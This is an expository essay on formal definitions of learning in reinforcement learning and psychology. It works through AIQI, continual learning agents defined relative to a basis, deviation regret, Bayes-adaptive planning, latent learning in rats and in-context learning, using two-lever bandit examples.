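Kim and Lee prove that, with probability 1, AIQI eventually comes within any chosen margin ε of the best possible value and stays there. AIXI can't do this for small margins, because no deterministic agent can. The proof holds for any prior that gives the truth some weight. But it compares the agent only with what is still possible from its current situation, so the objection about traps applies here too.

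AIQI must give some weight to the true hypothesis, but that hypothesis is hard to include in its list. The return after an action depends on what AIQI does next, which depends on its predictions, which depend on its list of hypotheses. So the list has to include a correct description of the results of using the list itself. This is circular in the same way as the Bellman equation, and it can also be solved. The solution uses a reflective oracle, an imaginary device that answers questions about the probable output of programs that can themselves consult the device. Benja Fallenstein and colleagues proved in 2015 that such a device is mathematically possible.

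AIQI shows that an agent can learn by updating weights without having beliefs about the environment itself. But such an agent can learn less from another agent's experience. Suppose it watches someone else play the two rooms, where "go" leads to room 2 and "press" then gives a reward of 1, but this player nearly always waits in room 2. An agent with a model of the environment would learn that pressing gives a reward and conclude that going is worth 0.9, while an agent that predicts returns would learn only that little reward tends to follow "go". Kim and Lee prove that AIQI can fail to learn the best policy from another agent's experience even where this is possible, whereas AIXI succeeds whenever any agent can.

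### An agent inside the world it predicts

So far, the agent's hypotheses have been about something separate from itself, which causes trouble when the environment contains other agents of the same kind. AIXI's list contains only environments that programs can generate, and no program can compute AIXI, so an environment with a second AIXI in it is not on the list and the guarantee about predictions no longer applies. Adding the missing environments one by one doesn't help, because a longer list changes what each agent does, which creates new environments missing from the other agent's list. Meulemans and colleagues describe this as a circular dependency and explain that the remedy is a list that already contains the agents defined by it. Reflective oracles provide one such list, and Meulemans and colleagues construct another.

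They go further and remove the separation between agent and environment from the hypotheses. A hypothesis is now a "universe" λ, which gives probabilities for the agent's own actions as well as for its percepts. The agent updates its weights twice in each step, once for the action that it takes and once for what it then perceives. The rule for the action is

w(λ | h, a) = w(λ | h) × λ(a | h) / ρ(a | h),

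where ρ is the mixture of all the universes. (Since ρ depends on the weights and the weights on ρ, this may look circular. Meulemans and colleagues point out that the right-hand side always refers to a shorter history.)

This means the agent can learn about the world from its own choices. Suppose two copies of a program play a game in which each can cooperate or defect. If both cooperate, they get 0.6 each, and if both defect, they get 0.2 each. If only one defects, it gets 1 and the other gets 0. One copy gives equal weight to two possible universes. In the first, each copy independently cooperates with probability 0.9, and in the second, with probability 0.1. If this copy cooperates, the weight of the first universe rises to 0.9, and the probability that the other copy also cooperates rises from 0.5 to 0.82. Its expected reward is then about 0.49. If it defects, its expected reward is about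 0.34, so it cooperates.

An agent like AIXI, which treats its own action as separate from everything it predicts, would leave the probability at 0.5 in both cases. It would expect 0.3 from cooperating and 0.6 from defecting, so it would defect. Decision theorists have long disagreed about which agent is right. Some hold that an action is evidence about the world like any other event, while others hold that only its effects should count, and cooperating does not cause the other copy to cooperate. Meulemans and colleagues choose the evidential view, partly because it allows this kind of cooperation and partly because it suits current AI models, which predict actions and observations together. They acknowledge that one could instead take the causal view, under which the agent would update its weights on percepts alone, as AIXI does.

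The separation doesn't disappear entirely. To choose an action, the agent has to compare what would follow from each one. Meulemans and colleagues therefore replace the part of the mixture of universes that predicts the agent's own actions with a policy they can vary freely. The result is a function from a history and an action to probabilities of percepts, which fits the original definition of an environment.

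## Abel and colleagues: learning as switching among fixed policies

To tell whether an agent learns as AIXI does, we have to know the weights of its hypotheses. A definition based only on what an agent does would also cover animals, and machines whose inner workings nobody can read. Abel and colleagues proposed such a definition in 2023. They wanted to define continual reinforcement learning, which studies agents that should keep learning forever, so they needed to know what it means for an agent to stop learning.

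Abel and colleagues began with the way engineers build agents. An engineer chooses a set of possible behaviours, such as everything a neural network of a certain size can do with different weights, and then writes a procedure that switches from one behaviour to another as experience comes in. In this view, learning is a search through the set. They extend the view to every agent, including those that nobody built this way, but claim only that such an agent behaves as if it were searching.

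### Generating and reaching

As before, an agent is a function λ from histories to probabilities of actions. A basis is any non-empty set of such agents. A learning rule σ is a function that picks one member of the basis for each history. The basis generates the agent λ in an environment e if some learning rule reproduces exactly what λ does:

λ(h) = σ(h)(h), for every history h that can occur when λ acts in e.

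On the right, σ(h) is the member that the rule picks after history h, and σ(h)(h) gives that member's probabilities for the next action.

A second relation describes how a search ends. An agent reaches a basis if, after at least one possible history, it acts like a single member of the basis forever, whatever happens next. An agent is a continual learning agent relative to a basis if the basis generates it and it never reaches the basis.

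For the two-lever box, an obvious basis is the set of all fixed probabilities of pulling right, which are the policies of the MDP notation. The counting agent switches between "always right" and "always left" for about twenty pulls and then keeps to one of them, so it reaches the basis. The win-stay agent never reaches it, because an unrewarded pull always makes it change levers, whatever its history. It is therefore a continual learning agent relative to this basis. The coin-tossing agent and "always right" are already in the basis, so they have nothing to search for.

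Abel and colleagues prove that any agent λ in any environment can be described this way, because infinitely many bases generate λ without containing it. If the basis could contain λ, the result would be trivial, since every agent generates itself. In the proof, they number all the histories that can occur, then construct one base agent that copies λ after even-numbered histories and acts differently after odd-numbered ones, and a second that does the reverse. Neither is λ, but picking the first after even-numbered histories and the second after odd-numbered ones reproduces λ exactly. Three base agents that each copy λ after every third history also work, and so do four or five.

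So we can describe every agent as searching, and for any basis that generates it, the agent either reaches that basis or never does. Abel and colleagues take this implicit search to be "the behavioral signature of learning".

### Problems whose best agents never settle

The definition of a continual problem follows from this. It adds only a basis to an ordinary reinforcement learning problem, where a basis is a set of the available agents that generates all of them. The problem is one of continual reinforcement learning if none of the best available agents ever reaches the basis, so no member of the basis can be optimal. The original two-lever box fails this test because "always right" is optimal and belongs to the basis of fixed probabilities.

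Rojas and Lee (2025), in *Ergodic Risk Measures*, describe a problem similar to the box that passes. It has one state and two actions. The first action is better for a certain number of steps, then the second is better for a while, and the pattern repeats forever. No fixed choice is best, so the best agents have to keep switching. Abel and colleagues give the example of an agent that labels a stream of objects, gaining 1 for a correct label and losing 1 for a wrong one. With a basis of fixed classifiers, the problem is continual only if the labels or the objects change so much that no single classifier is optimal.

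An agent may need to keep learning even if its environment never changes. Rojas and Lee point out that an agent too simple to represent all of a large environment may have to adjust again each time it enters a different part. Kumar and colleagues (2025), in *Continual Learning as Computationally Constrained Reinforcement Learning*, likewise find that limits on computation can make it worth adapting forever in a stationary environment.

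Abel and colleagues ran one experiment, on a small grid world that contained ten different MDPs. All ten had the same squares and moves, but the walls and rewarding squares were in different places. At each step the environment switched MDPs with probability 0.001, or about once every thousand steps. The agent could see its square but not which MDP was active.

They compared two versions of Q-learning, both of which acted at random 15 per cent of the time. One kept its step size at 0.1, while the other shrank it towards zero, as the usual convergence theorem requires. Averaged over 250 runs, the version with the constant step size collected more reward. With a step size of 0.1, an old estimate keeps about a tenth of its influence after 22 updates, so the agent soon forgets the previous MDP. As the step size shrinks, each prediction error changes the table less, until the agent can barely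 respond to a switch.

Abel and colleagues call this conclusion unsurprising. It shows how much reward an agent loses by settling in a changing environment, but it doesn't test their definition, since the two reward curves would be the same under any definition of learning.

### One agent, two bases

The definition is problematic because it lets anyone choose the basis. For example, a basis could consist of one agent that pulls left on even-numbered pulls and right on odd-numbered ones, and a second that does the reverse. Relative to this basis, an agent that always pulls left copies the second base agent on pull 1, the first on pull 2, and continues to alternate. It can never settle on either, because each base agent pulls right on every other pull. It therefore meets the definition of a continual learning agent, although nothing it receives ever affects what it does.

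The same construction works for every agent, with two base agents that copy it on alternate pulls. We can get the opposite verdict just as easily by adding the win-stay agent to the basis. Abel and colleagues prove that an agent always reaches a basis that contains it, so the win-stay agent's search is then over before the first pull. Whether a problem counts as continual also depends on the basis. Adding the best agents to the basis turns a continual problem into an ordinary one, unless that would put every available agent in the basis.

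None of this is circular, because "learning rule" is only a name for a function from histories to agents, and its definition doesn't mention learning. But if any basis is allowed, every agent satisfies the definition of a continual learning agent, so the definition is empty. Once the basis is fixed, the definition separates some agents from others, and the objection is then that the result depends on which basis was chosen.

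A problem remains even with a sensible basis, because a learning rule doesn't have to use what the agent receives. The table uses the basis of fixed probabilities and adds an agent that alternates between the levers forever.

| Agent | Do rewards affect its pulls? | Its search through the fixed probabilities |
|---|---|---|
| Always right | No | Over from the start |
| Coin-tossing | No | Over from the start |
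| Counting | Yes | Ends after about twenty pulls |
| Win-stay | Yes | Never ends |
| Alternating | No | Never ends |

The alternating agent learns nothing, yet it has the same status as the win-stay agent. Rojas and Lee's problem has a similar weakness. If the levers swap roles every hundred pulls, an agent with the timetable built in will earn as much as any agent can while ignoring every reward. It never settles on one lever, so under the definition it never stops learning. The definition could be fixed by requiring that the switches depend on what the agent receives, much as Mitchell's definition had to require that the improvement result from the feedback.

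The word "forever" also creates problems. Suppose an agent records the average reward from each lever. Nine times in ten it pulls the lever with the higher average, and otherwise it picks at random. With probability 1, it will favour the right lever from some point on. But it still counts as a continual learner, because after any history, enough bad luck on the right could reverse the averages and make it switch again. Conversely, suppose a win-stay agent gives up and pulls left forever if its first ten pulls all fail to pay, which happens in about one run in ten thousand. That one possible history is enough to disqualify it as a continual learner. Abel and colleagues mention variants that would handle such cases, for instance by considering what the agent does with probability 1 or whether it comes close to a base agent. They also prove that no algorithm can decide in general whether a given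 agent reaches a given basis.

### Does the choice of basis matter?

Abel and colleagues themselves ask whether dependence on the basis makes their definition vacuous, and they give two reasons for thinking it doesn't. First, they conjecture that any definition of continual learning that uses ideas like "learning" and "convergence" will rest on an arbitrarily chosen reference object. They put more weight on the second reason, that the choice is not free in practice. Someone who builds an agent from a neural network has already picked all the settings of that network's weights as the basis. Memory and computing power limit the size of the network, and the learning rule is a particular method such as gradient descent, which moves the weights in the direction that most improves performance.

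The second reason is a good one for engineers. Nobody designing a lever-pulling program would propose the two base agents that alternate, and if we take a real network's weights as the basis, there is a fact about whether the agent has settled. But that fact is about the network, and we can't infer it from the behaviour. A network with frozen weights could still remember the last pull and play win-stay. It would have stopped learning relative to the settings of its weights, but it would never stop relative to the fixed probabilities of pulling right. And a pigeon has no designer whose choice of basis we could adopt.

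Abel, Barreto and colleagues (2025) defend the first reason at greater length in *Agency Is Frame-Dependent*. They argue that whether something is an agent depends on a frame of reference, a set of prior decisions about its boundary, what causes its actions, which goals are meaningful and which changes count as adaptation. On adaptation they follow the engineer Lotfi Zadeh, who wrote in 1963 that every system is adaptive with respect to something. A policy that does different things in different states is adaptive if any change of output counts, but viewed as a whole it is one fixed function and adapts to nothing. They describe the argument as philosophical and leave open how to choose a frame.

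Dependence on a choice of basis can be harmless. Speed depends on a frame of reference, but passengers on two trains who disagree about their speeds will agree about whether the trains collide. A similar fact that holds for every basis would help here. The obvious candidate is whether what the agent receives affects what it does.

*Plasticity as the Mirror of Empowerment* defines a measure of this that does not use a basis. For a given environment, the measure adds up how much information the agent's observations carry about each of its actions, beyond what its earlier actions reveal. An agent's plasticity is the largest such total over a chosen set of environments. In the two-lever box, if the reward counts as part of what the agent observes, the "always left" agent, the coin-tosser and the alternating agent all score zero. The win-stay agent's next pull depends on whether the last one was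 rewarded, so the agent scores about 0.72 bits per pull.

Plasticity excludes the counterexamples to the 2023 definition, but it can't replace that definition, because a thermostat also has plasticity, as does any fixed policy that acts differently in different states. To separate learning from mere reaction, we have to specify which reactions belong to a single fixed policy, and a basis is a way to do this. So the conjecture may well be right. The weak point is that the choice of basis is arbitrary, since for any agent the theory allows one basis on which the agent learns and another on which it doesn't.

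### Counting internal states

In *On the Convergence of Bounded Agents*, also from 2023, the same six researchers ask when an agent has converged, using its internal states instead of a basis. A bounded agent has a finite set of these states, a starting state, a policy that gives the probability of each action in each state, and an update function that computes the next state from the present state, the last action and the new observation. An internal state includes everything about the agent, such as its memory, its weights and its rules for changing them. Any program on a real computer fits this description if it has no access to random bits for its updates.

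An agent's minimal size at time t is the smallest number of internal states that could reproduce its behaviour from then on. The agent's behaviour has converged when this number can no longer fall. The counting agent needs many states at first to keep track of the pulls and payouts, but only one after twenty pulls. The win-stay agent always needs two states, one for each lever. "Always left" needs one from the start, so the trick with the alternating basis doesn't change its minimal size.

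This improves on the basis in one way, because the minimal size depends only on the agent's behaviour and the environment. But the minimal size is a whole number that never rises and can't go below 1, so it must eventually stop falling. Every bounded agent therefore converges in this sense, including a computer that runs Q-learning with a constant step size and keeps adjusting to new MDPs. If this kind of convergence were the end of learning, no machine could be a continual learner. Abel and colleagues claim only that in many cases an agent that converges has stopped learning.

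A second measure, called distortion, is the largest difference in expected future performance between two times when the agent is in the same internal state. Suppose the levers swap roles every hundred pulls, the discount factor is 0.9, and an agent with a single internal state always pulls right. Its expected return is close to 8 at the start of a good stretch and close to 2 at the start of a bad one, so its distortion stays near 6. If the same agent also has a clock that counts to 200 and restarts, but the clock doesn't affect its pulls, it is in the same internal state only at the same point in the cycle, and its distortion is zero. The two agents behave identically, so distortion depends on the agent's internal makeup as well as its behavior.

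The two measures agree for simple problems. For example, an agent that eventually pulls levers with fixed probabilities in an ordinary bandit has a minimal size of 1 and no distortion. But in general, either measure can stop falling before the other, so "the agent has converged" can mean two different things.

### Regret in the worlds an agent finds itself in

Another approach is to leave learning undefined and ask only whether an agent adapts well. In *Rethinking the Foundations for Continual Reinforcement Learning*, Bowling and Elelimy (2025) object to several of the field's habits, including the search for a fixed optimal policy and the assumption that an agent can return to earlier situations. That assumption holds for a program that can replay a game of Go from any position, but not for a person, who can't go back to an earlier moment.

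Bowling and Elelimy use the history-based model of an environment, which they call a history process, and add no assumptions about its structure. After any history h, what remains of the environment is itself an environment in which h has already happened. They call these environments the worlds that the agent finds itself in, and they judge the agent by how well it does in each.

The comparison uses deviations. A deviation φ is a systematic change to the agent's policies, such as "whatever policy you were going to use, always pull right instead". In the version that Elelimy, Szepesvari and colleagues (2025) published later the same year under the same title, the deviation regret of an agent λ over T steps is

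ρ(φ, λ, e) = (1/T) Σ { E[Gₜ | φ(σ), hₜ₋₁] − E[Gₜ | σ, hₜ₋₁] }, summed over t from 1 to T.

Here hₜ₋₁ is the history before step t, σ is the agent's own learning rule, φ(σ) is that rule with the deviation applied, and Gₜ is the discounted reward over a fixed number of steps from t onwards. The first expectation is the value of Gₜ the agent could have expected if it had deviated from step t onwards, and the second is the value it could expect without deviating. Discounting starts again at every step, so late worlds count as much as early ones. If the regret approaches zero for every deviation in a chosen set, no deviation in that set would have helped on average. The idea comes from game theory, where *Hindsight and Sequential Rationality of Correlated Play* (2020) introduced the term "hindsight rational" for a player with no regret of this kind.

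In the original box, with Gₜ covering a single pull, the agent that always pulls left has a regret of 0.8 − 0.2 = 0.6 for not always pulling right. The win-stay agent's long-run regret is 0.12. The first agent fails whatever basis we choose, and adding more deviations to the set can only make the test harder to pass. But an agent that always pulls right has no regret, even though it learns nothing. It would fail in the mirror-image box, so an agent has to learn only if we require its regret to go to zero in every environment.

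One objection is that nobody can know what would have happened under a deviation. Elelimy and colleagues answer that an agent can estimate it if it acts with enough randomness. For the coin-tossing agent, the deviation "always right" would have made each right pull twice as likely and each left pull impossible, so we double the rewards from right pulls and count those from left pulls as zero. The average over all pulls is then 0.5 × 2 × 0.8 = 0.8, which is correct. Elelimy and colleagues prove that such estimates approach the truth if every action always has at least some minimum probability. But the estimates may be very noisy. If that minimum is 0.05 and the comparison covers ten steps, a single run of events can receive a weight of up to 20¹⁰, or about ten trillion.

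A second objection is that an agent that had deviated earlier would by now be in a different state. Elelimy and colleagues deliberately leave this out of deviation regret, and they defend the choice with an example. An agent in one of two states can stay or switch to the other. Staying gives a reward of 2 per step in the starting state and 1 in the other, while switching always gives −10. The discount factor is 0.5. Staying in the starting state forever has a return of 4. An agent that has explored and landed in the second state can get 2 by staying, but only −10 + 0.5 × 4 = −8 by going back. Policy regret would keep comparing this agent with the return of 4 it gave up. Deviation regret compares it only with the best it can do from its current state, which is to stay. With a discount factor above 11/12, going back would give a higher return than staying, and the agent would incur deviation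 regret if it stayed.

Elelimy and colleagues concede a third objection, that deviation regret can't rank agents. Suppose an agent's first move, made without knowing anything about the consequences, leads either to endless rock-paper-scissors against an opponent who always plays rock, or to endless Go against a strong player. Two agents that choose differently end up in different environments, so comparing their regrets means little. But comparing their total rewards would mostly measure luck in the first move. Elelimy and colleagues recommend deviation regret for judging whether an agent adapts effectively, and accept that leaderboards may still need expected return.

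The last objection, that an agent might end up where there is nothing to learn, is the hardest to answer. Elelimy and colleagues propose lengthening the comparison period slowly, so that an agent that could escape will eventually regret not doing so. If there is no way out, they say, the agent is doing the best it can in its world. The same trap problem affects agents like BayesExp. In a box where the first right pull stops both levers from ever giving reward again, an agent that pulls right at once regrets only that one step. Its average regret over T steps shrinks to zero, so it passes the test, as does an agent that avoids the trap by always pulling left.

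The measure is useful where such traps are absent, as an experiment by Elelimy and colleagues illustrates. They took a standard simulated task in which a jointed body learns to swim, and removed the resets that normally return it to its starting position. They then trained ten agents for 50 million steps each with PPO, a widely used algorithm for improving policies. All ten learned for a while, then failed within the first 20 million steps. A graph of rewards shows this collapse but not whether the agent could have avoided it. For the deviations, Elelimy and colleagues used earlier saved copies of each agent's network. After the failures, the best of these copies would almost always have earned more than the agent did, so the network was capable of a better policy that the agent no longer used.

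### Systems that go on learning in use

Abel, Ho and Harutyunyan (2024), in *Three Dogmas of Reinforcement Learning*, count "learning as finding a solution" among the field's unexamined assumptions, a complaint that lies behind all this work. On that assumption, a program learns backgammon or Go until it plays well enough, and can then stop learning. The assumption fits the original two-lever box, where there is nothing to do beyond finding the solution. They would rather treat learning as adaptation that may have no end, though they acknowledge that this leaves open how to define such learning and measure its progress. They also quote Sutton and Barto's remark that an agent tries to increase its reward without necessarily ever reaching the maximum, so their criticism is aimed more at the field's habits than at its textbook.

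In *Position*, a paper on reinforcement learning systems in practical use, Behdin, Roice and Mesbahi (2026) turn the complaint into advice. Engineers usually train an agent and then freeze it, as the makers of the Gran Turismo program did. Behdin and colleagues argue that an agent should keep learning if it is too limited to find an optimal policy and still receives a reward signal in use. Its environment will change, partly because of its own actions, and people may change its goals. They exempt cases like checkers, where a program has already solved the game.

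Their examples include Cursor Tab, a tool that suggests code to programmers and handled over 400 million requests a day. Its makers collected users' reactions and released an updated policy about every two hours. The tool then made 21 per cent fewer suggestions, and its acceptance rate rose by 28 per cent. In 2021 the ride company Lyft introduced a system that kept learning how to match drivers with passengers, which brought in over $30 million a year in extra revenue. Behdin and colleagues don't compare either system with a copy trained on the same feedback and then frozen. The figures are therefore better evidence that feedback from real use is valuable than that learning should never stop.

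Behdin and colleagues use the 2023 definition to define a continual learner, and note that changing the set of policies or the learning rule can change whether an agent counts as one. In one example in *Position*, the answer also depends on what we include in the agent. Like a continual learner, a company that freezes its agent and retrains it whenever performance drops never settles on one policy. Behdin and colleagues accept that periodic retraining is a legitimate learning rule, but object that people outside the agent decide when to retrain. If we count those people and their servers as part of the agent, it is already a continual learner.

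Other researchers treat the definition as a starting point and add conditions. *Continual Reinforcement Learning Is an Integration Problem* (2026) adds requirements about resources and how an experiment runs, and lists ten properties that a good continual learner should have. According to the paper, having all ten would not prove that an agent is a continual learner, and an agent might be one without having them all.

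## Is learning a change in behaviour or a change in the learner?

In the history-based model, an agent is one function from histories to probabilities of actions, and a function does not change. Before the first pull, the counting agent's function already specifies what it will do after every possible run of rewards. AIXI's equation also stays the same throughout. If learning means a change in the agent, then no agent in this model learns, even though the counting agent behaves just as people expect a learner to.

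Part of the puzzle arises because the function takes the whole history as input at every step, whereas a machine attached to the box gets only the latest result. For the machine to act differently after two histories that ended in the same way, something else must differ when it acts, such as a count in its memory, a pencil mark on paper or, as with Shannon's mouse, a relay under the floor. So any machine whose pulls depend on earlier rewards must contain or use a part that changes, even though the function that describes it stays fixed.

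### Turning learning into planning

The Bayes-adaptive MDP makes this changing part explicit. It starts from an MDP whose probabilities the agent does not know and adds the agent's beliefs about them to the state. The enlarged problem is also an ordinary MDP, and all its probabilities are known.

Suppose an agent in the two-lever box knows only that each lever has some fixed chance of paying, and at first treats every chance from 0 to 1 as equally likely. Its beliefs then depend on just four counts, the payouts and failures of each lever. If a lever has paid a times and failed b times, the chance that it pays next is

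p = (a + 1) / (a + b + 2).

An untried lever has a chance of 1/2, and one that has paid on its only pull has a chance of 2/3. Pulling a lever adds 1 to its payouts with probability p, and otherwise adds 1 to its failures. The counts are the states of the enlarged MDP, and their values obey a Bellman equation:

v(n) = max [p (1 + γv(n⁺)) + (1 − p) γv(n⁻)], taking the better of the two levers.

Here n stands for all four counts, n⁺ for the counts after one more payout from the chosen lever, and n⁻ for the counts after one more failure. Anyone can solve this equation as accurately as they like without ever touching the box. The solution is a table that gives a lever for each set of counts. These are some of its rows for a discount factor of 0.9:

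| Right: paid, failed | Left: paid, failed | Chance that right pays next | Chance that left pays next | Best lever |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0, 0 | 0, 0 | 0.50 | 0.50 | Either |
| 1, 0 | 0, 0 | 0.67 | 0.50 | Right |
| 0, 1 | 0, 0 | 0.33 | 0.50 | Left |
| 2, 0 | 0, 0 | 0.75 | 0.50 | Right |
| 1, 1 | 0, 0 | 0.50 | 0.50 | Left |
| 0, 1 | 1, 0 | 0.33 | 0.67 | Left |
| 0, 1 | 0, 1 | 0.33 | 0.33 | Either |
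| 3, 2 | 0, 0 | 0.57 | 0.50 | Left |

When the right lever has given a reward once and failed once, and the left lever is untried, both are equally good for the next pull, but the agent has more to find out about the left one. With two pulls to go and no discounting, pulling either lever first gives an average of 0.5 now. The average on the last pull is 0.55 after pulling right and 0.58 after pulling left, because a single result changes the estimate for an untried lever more.

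In the bottom row, the best plan is to pull the lever that is less likely to pay. John Gittins showed in the 1970s that one can find the best plan by scoring each lever separately and pulling the one with the higher score. A lever's score is the smallest guaranteed reward per pull that would persuade someone to give up the chance to try it. An untried lever scores 0.70, and one that has paid three times in five scores 0.66.

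Twenty pulls can go in about a trillion ways, but a table for the first twenty pulls needs only 8,855 rows. In the actual box, an agent that follows the table starts with an expected reward of 0.5 per pull and eventually gets close to 0.8. Somebody did all the planning before the first pull, so the agent only adds to a count and looks up a row.

Under Mitchell's definition, this agent learns because the feedback improves its rewards. But in the enlarged MDP, its policy is the table, which never changes; only the state changes. In the one-state notation, the policy would change instead, as with the win-stay agent. The counts and the pulls change in either notation, and the remaining question is which of those two changes is the learning.

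### Definitions that do not mention reward

Psychologists and biologists have long argued about whether learning is a change in behaviour or a change in the learner. *Embracing multiple definitions of learning* (Barron, Hebets and colleagues, 2015) collects dozens of definitions from several fields. Some describe learning as the processing of information or experience, others as a change in behaviour, and others as a change in the mechanisms that produce behaviour. The paper puts Mitchell's definition among those that equate learning with a change in behaviour.

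The most carefully defended behavioural definition comes from the psychologist Jan De Houwer and two colleagues, who proposed in 2013 that learning is a change in an organism's behaviour that results from regularities in its environment. Johansson (2024), in *Machine Psychology*, explains that a regularity is any pattern beyond a single occurrence, such as one event repeating or two events happening together. De Houwer and Sean Hughes later extended the definition from organisms to systems of any kind. In an interview for the Association for Psychological Science's *A Broader Definition of Learning Could Help Stimulate Interdisciplinary Research*, De Houwer called the definition "mechanism-free" and said that even evolution could count as learning by a species.

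The definition is not circular, because one can recognise behaviour, regularities and causes without knowing what learning is. It is also not empty, because it excludes the coin-tossing agent and the alternating agent, whose pulls do not depend on anything they receive. A simple thermostat responds to 18 degrees in the same way whatever the temperature was before, so the definition excludes it too, whereas the plasticity measure could not separate it from a learner.

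But it includes some changes few people would call learning. Years of running on hard pavements can wear out someone's knees and change how they run. The pavements are a regularity in the environment, and they caused the change in behaviour. Barron and colleagues report the more general objection that definitions based on behaviour have trouble separating learning from fatigue, damage and changes in motivation.

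Their own proposal defines learning as a structured updating of a system's properties, based on the processing of new information. They insist that a change in behaviour is only evidence of learning. This definition is also free of circularity as long as "information" is defined independently of learning, but it comes closer to being empty because it could cover very simple devices. A kitchen scale updates the position of its needle when something is placed on it, and a camera updates its memory with every picture. The word "structured" may be there to exclude such cases, but the paper does not define it.

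Lövdén, Hansson and Voits (2026), in *Learning*, combine the two approaches. They define learning as a system's processing of information from its environment that changes its properties, and thereby both its "behavioral potential" (the range of things it could do) and its reactions to that same information. Someone meets the last condition if they react differently when they read for a second time that Paris is the capital of France. This condition excludes the kitchen scale, because the same bag of flour moves the needle by the same amount every time.

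Lövdén and colleagues say that their definition is not circular, and as written it isn't. But it depends heavily on the word "information", which they leave each discipline to define. They want the word to exclude injuries. In the statistical sense that the plasticity measure uses, however, a limp carries information about the fall that caused it. A narrower sense would exclude the limp, but if that sense amounted to "whatever a system takes in when it learns", the definition would become circular. Reinforcement learning avoids this difficulty because its model lists in advance everything the agent can receive. A fall that damages a robot's leg is not on the list of observations, although the reading from a sensor in the leg may be.

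Behavioural potential can also be defined exactly in the history-based model. Two histories with the same actions but different observations or rewards can be extended with the same further actions and results. If the agent's function gives different probabilities after some such extension, the earlier difference has altered the agent's potential. Sutton and Barto define the state of an environment in much the same way, by what would follow from it. The counting agent passes this test, but the thermostat fails it, as does the win-stay agent, whose next pull depends only on its last pull and the result. Under De Houwer's definition, the win-stay agent would be a learner, because a payout that follows a pull is two events occurring together.

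All three definitions have trouble with a vending machine that charges two coins for a drink. The first coin has no visible effect, but it changes the machine's stored credit, so the second coin produces a drink. The machine has processed information from its environment and now reacts differently to the same information because of a repeated event. Many of the older definitions in Barron and colleagues' collection contain a phrase like "relatively permanent", which would exclude the vending machine if its credit lapses after a minute. That phrase would also exclude an agent that wipes its counts at the end of each game. No definition in the collection specifies how long the change must last.

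### Rats that knew more than they showed

Learning that does not yet show in behaviour is the main difficulty for De Houwer's definition. Lövdén and colleagues call this the "behavioral silence" problem. Psychologists call such learning latent learning. *Latent learning* (2025), a paper on memory in animals and AI models, traces the idea to Blodgett's 1929 experiments with rats. Edward Tolman and C. H. Honzik published the best-known experiment in 1930.

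UCF Pressbooks' *Psych in Real Life* describes how they ran three groups of hungry rats through a maze with many junctions. Doors and curtains kept the rats from seeing what lay ahead. One group found food at the end on every run, one never did, and one found none on the first ten runs but found it from the eleventh run on. The textbook's graphs give these averages for wrong turns:

| Group | Run 1 | Run 11 | Run 12 |
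|---|---|---|---|
| Always fed | 30 | 8 | 5 |
| Fed from run 11 | 30 | 16 | 5 |
| Never fed | 30 | 16 | 16 |

The rats in the middle row did not find food until the end of run 11, so it could not affect their behaviour before run 12. The always-fed rats were down to 16 wrong turns by their sixth run and took six more runs to get to 5. The late-fed rats went from 16 to 5 after a single meal. Ormrod (2008) reports that they later did better than the always-fed group.

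These numbers may not be plain error counts. Tufts University's *Discovery of the Learning/Performance distinction* charts the same three groups over 22 days on a similar scale from 0 to 30, but labels it as average time multiplied by a constant. The comparison between the groups does not depend on the unit, but the exact figures don't deserve much weight.

The two-room example suggests that a learner could do this if it recorded where each action leads. Suppose "press" gives no reward for the first ten episodes. A Q-learning agent's estimates start at 0 and its errors are all 0, so its table does not change. When "press" gives a reward in episode 11, only the estimate for "press" rises, and in episode 12 the agent still chooses at random in the first room. An agent that records where each action leads would already have stored that "go" leads to the second room, so one reward would be enough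 for it to work out that it should go there at once. The difference would be much larger in a maze with many junctions, because the value of the food would spread back through the Q-learning agent's table by only one junction per run.

So the late-fed rats did not behave like this simple form of Q-learning. Tolman concluded that they had formed a mental map of the maze. Jensen (2006), in *Behaviorism, latent learning, and cognitive maps*, reviewed 48 introductory textbooks and found some claiming that these experiments prove beyond doubt that learning needs no reinforcement, or that a mental map is the only possible explanation. He considers both claims errors that go further than the evidence. The table gives some reason for his caution, because the unfed rats also improved, from 30 wrong turns to 16. Something other than food changed their behaviour, and it may have been an unintended reinforcer,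 such as getting out of the maze at the end of a run.

The definitions differ on what the late-fed rats had learned by the end of the tenth run. For Barron and colleagues, the rats had already learned the way if their brains had stored information about it. They had also learned it under Lövdén and colleagues' definition, because their potential had changed, in that they would run straight to the end if they had a reason to. De Houwer's definition can cover the result too, since a cause can have a delayed effect, and the first ten runs, together with the food, caused the improvement on run 12. But a change in behaviour has to occur before anyone can attribute it to those runs. If one of these rats had died after its tenth run, only its improvement from 30 to 16 would count as learning under De Houwer's definition.

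This seems to be a real disadvantage. A glass can be fragile without ever breaking, and it's natural to think the dead rat had learned the maze as well as the others had. But the only reason to believe this is that the survivors changed their behaviour when they found food. De Houwer's definition describes the evidence that researchers had in 1930, and Lövdén and colleagues' definition describes what those researchers inferred from it.

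### Networks whose weights no longer change

Neural networks pose the opposite problem, because their behaviour can improve while their weights, which engineers usually associate with learning, stay fixed. Training adjusts the weights, but a network also has activations, which it recalculates at every step. In a recurrent network, the new activations depend partly on the old ones, so they can serve as a memory.

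In 2016, "RL²" trained a recurrent network on many tasks, feeding the network's last action and reward back into it. The weights were then frozen, and the network still improved with practice on tasks it had not seen. In 2022, algorithm distillation achieved something similar by training a transformer, the type of network used in language models, on records of another program learning. Researchers now call this in-context learning. It is routine in language models, which can pick up a new task from a few examples in a prompt.

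A network with a single memory unit is enough to see how this works. Let m be the unit's activation, starting at 0. After each pull in the two-lever box, the network receives x, which is +1 if the result favours the right lever (the right lever paid, or the left one failed) and −1 otherwise. It then updates m by

m ← 1 × m + 1 × x.

The two 1s are the network's weights, and they do not change. The network pulls right if m is positive, pulls left if m is negative, and chooses at random if m is 0. This is the best policy for an agent given only that the box is either the original or its mirror image.

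| Pull | Expected reward with the memory | Expected reward if someone resets m after every pull |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.50 | 0.50 |
| 2 | 0.68 | 0.50 |
| 4 | 0.74 | 0.50 |
| 10 | 0.79 | 0.50 |

The figures are the same in the mirror-image box, so the network is not simply biased towards the right lever. With random feedback, its expected reward would stay at 0.5. It therefore learns by Mitchell's definition, even if the feedback must cause the improvement. It also learns by De Houwer's definition, because regularities in the payouts change its pulls. It meets Barron and colleagues' definition as long as m counts as a property of the system, and it meets Lövdén and colleagues' definition because the evidence stored in m alters how it will respond to later results.

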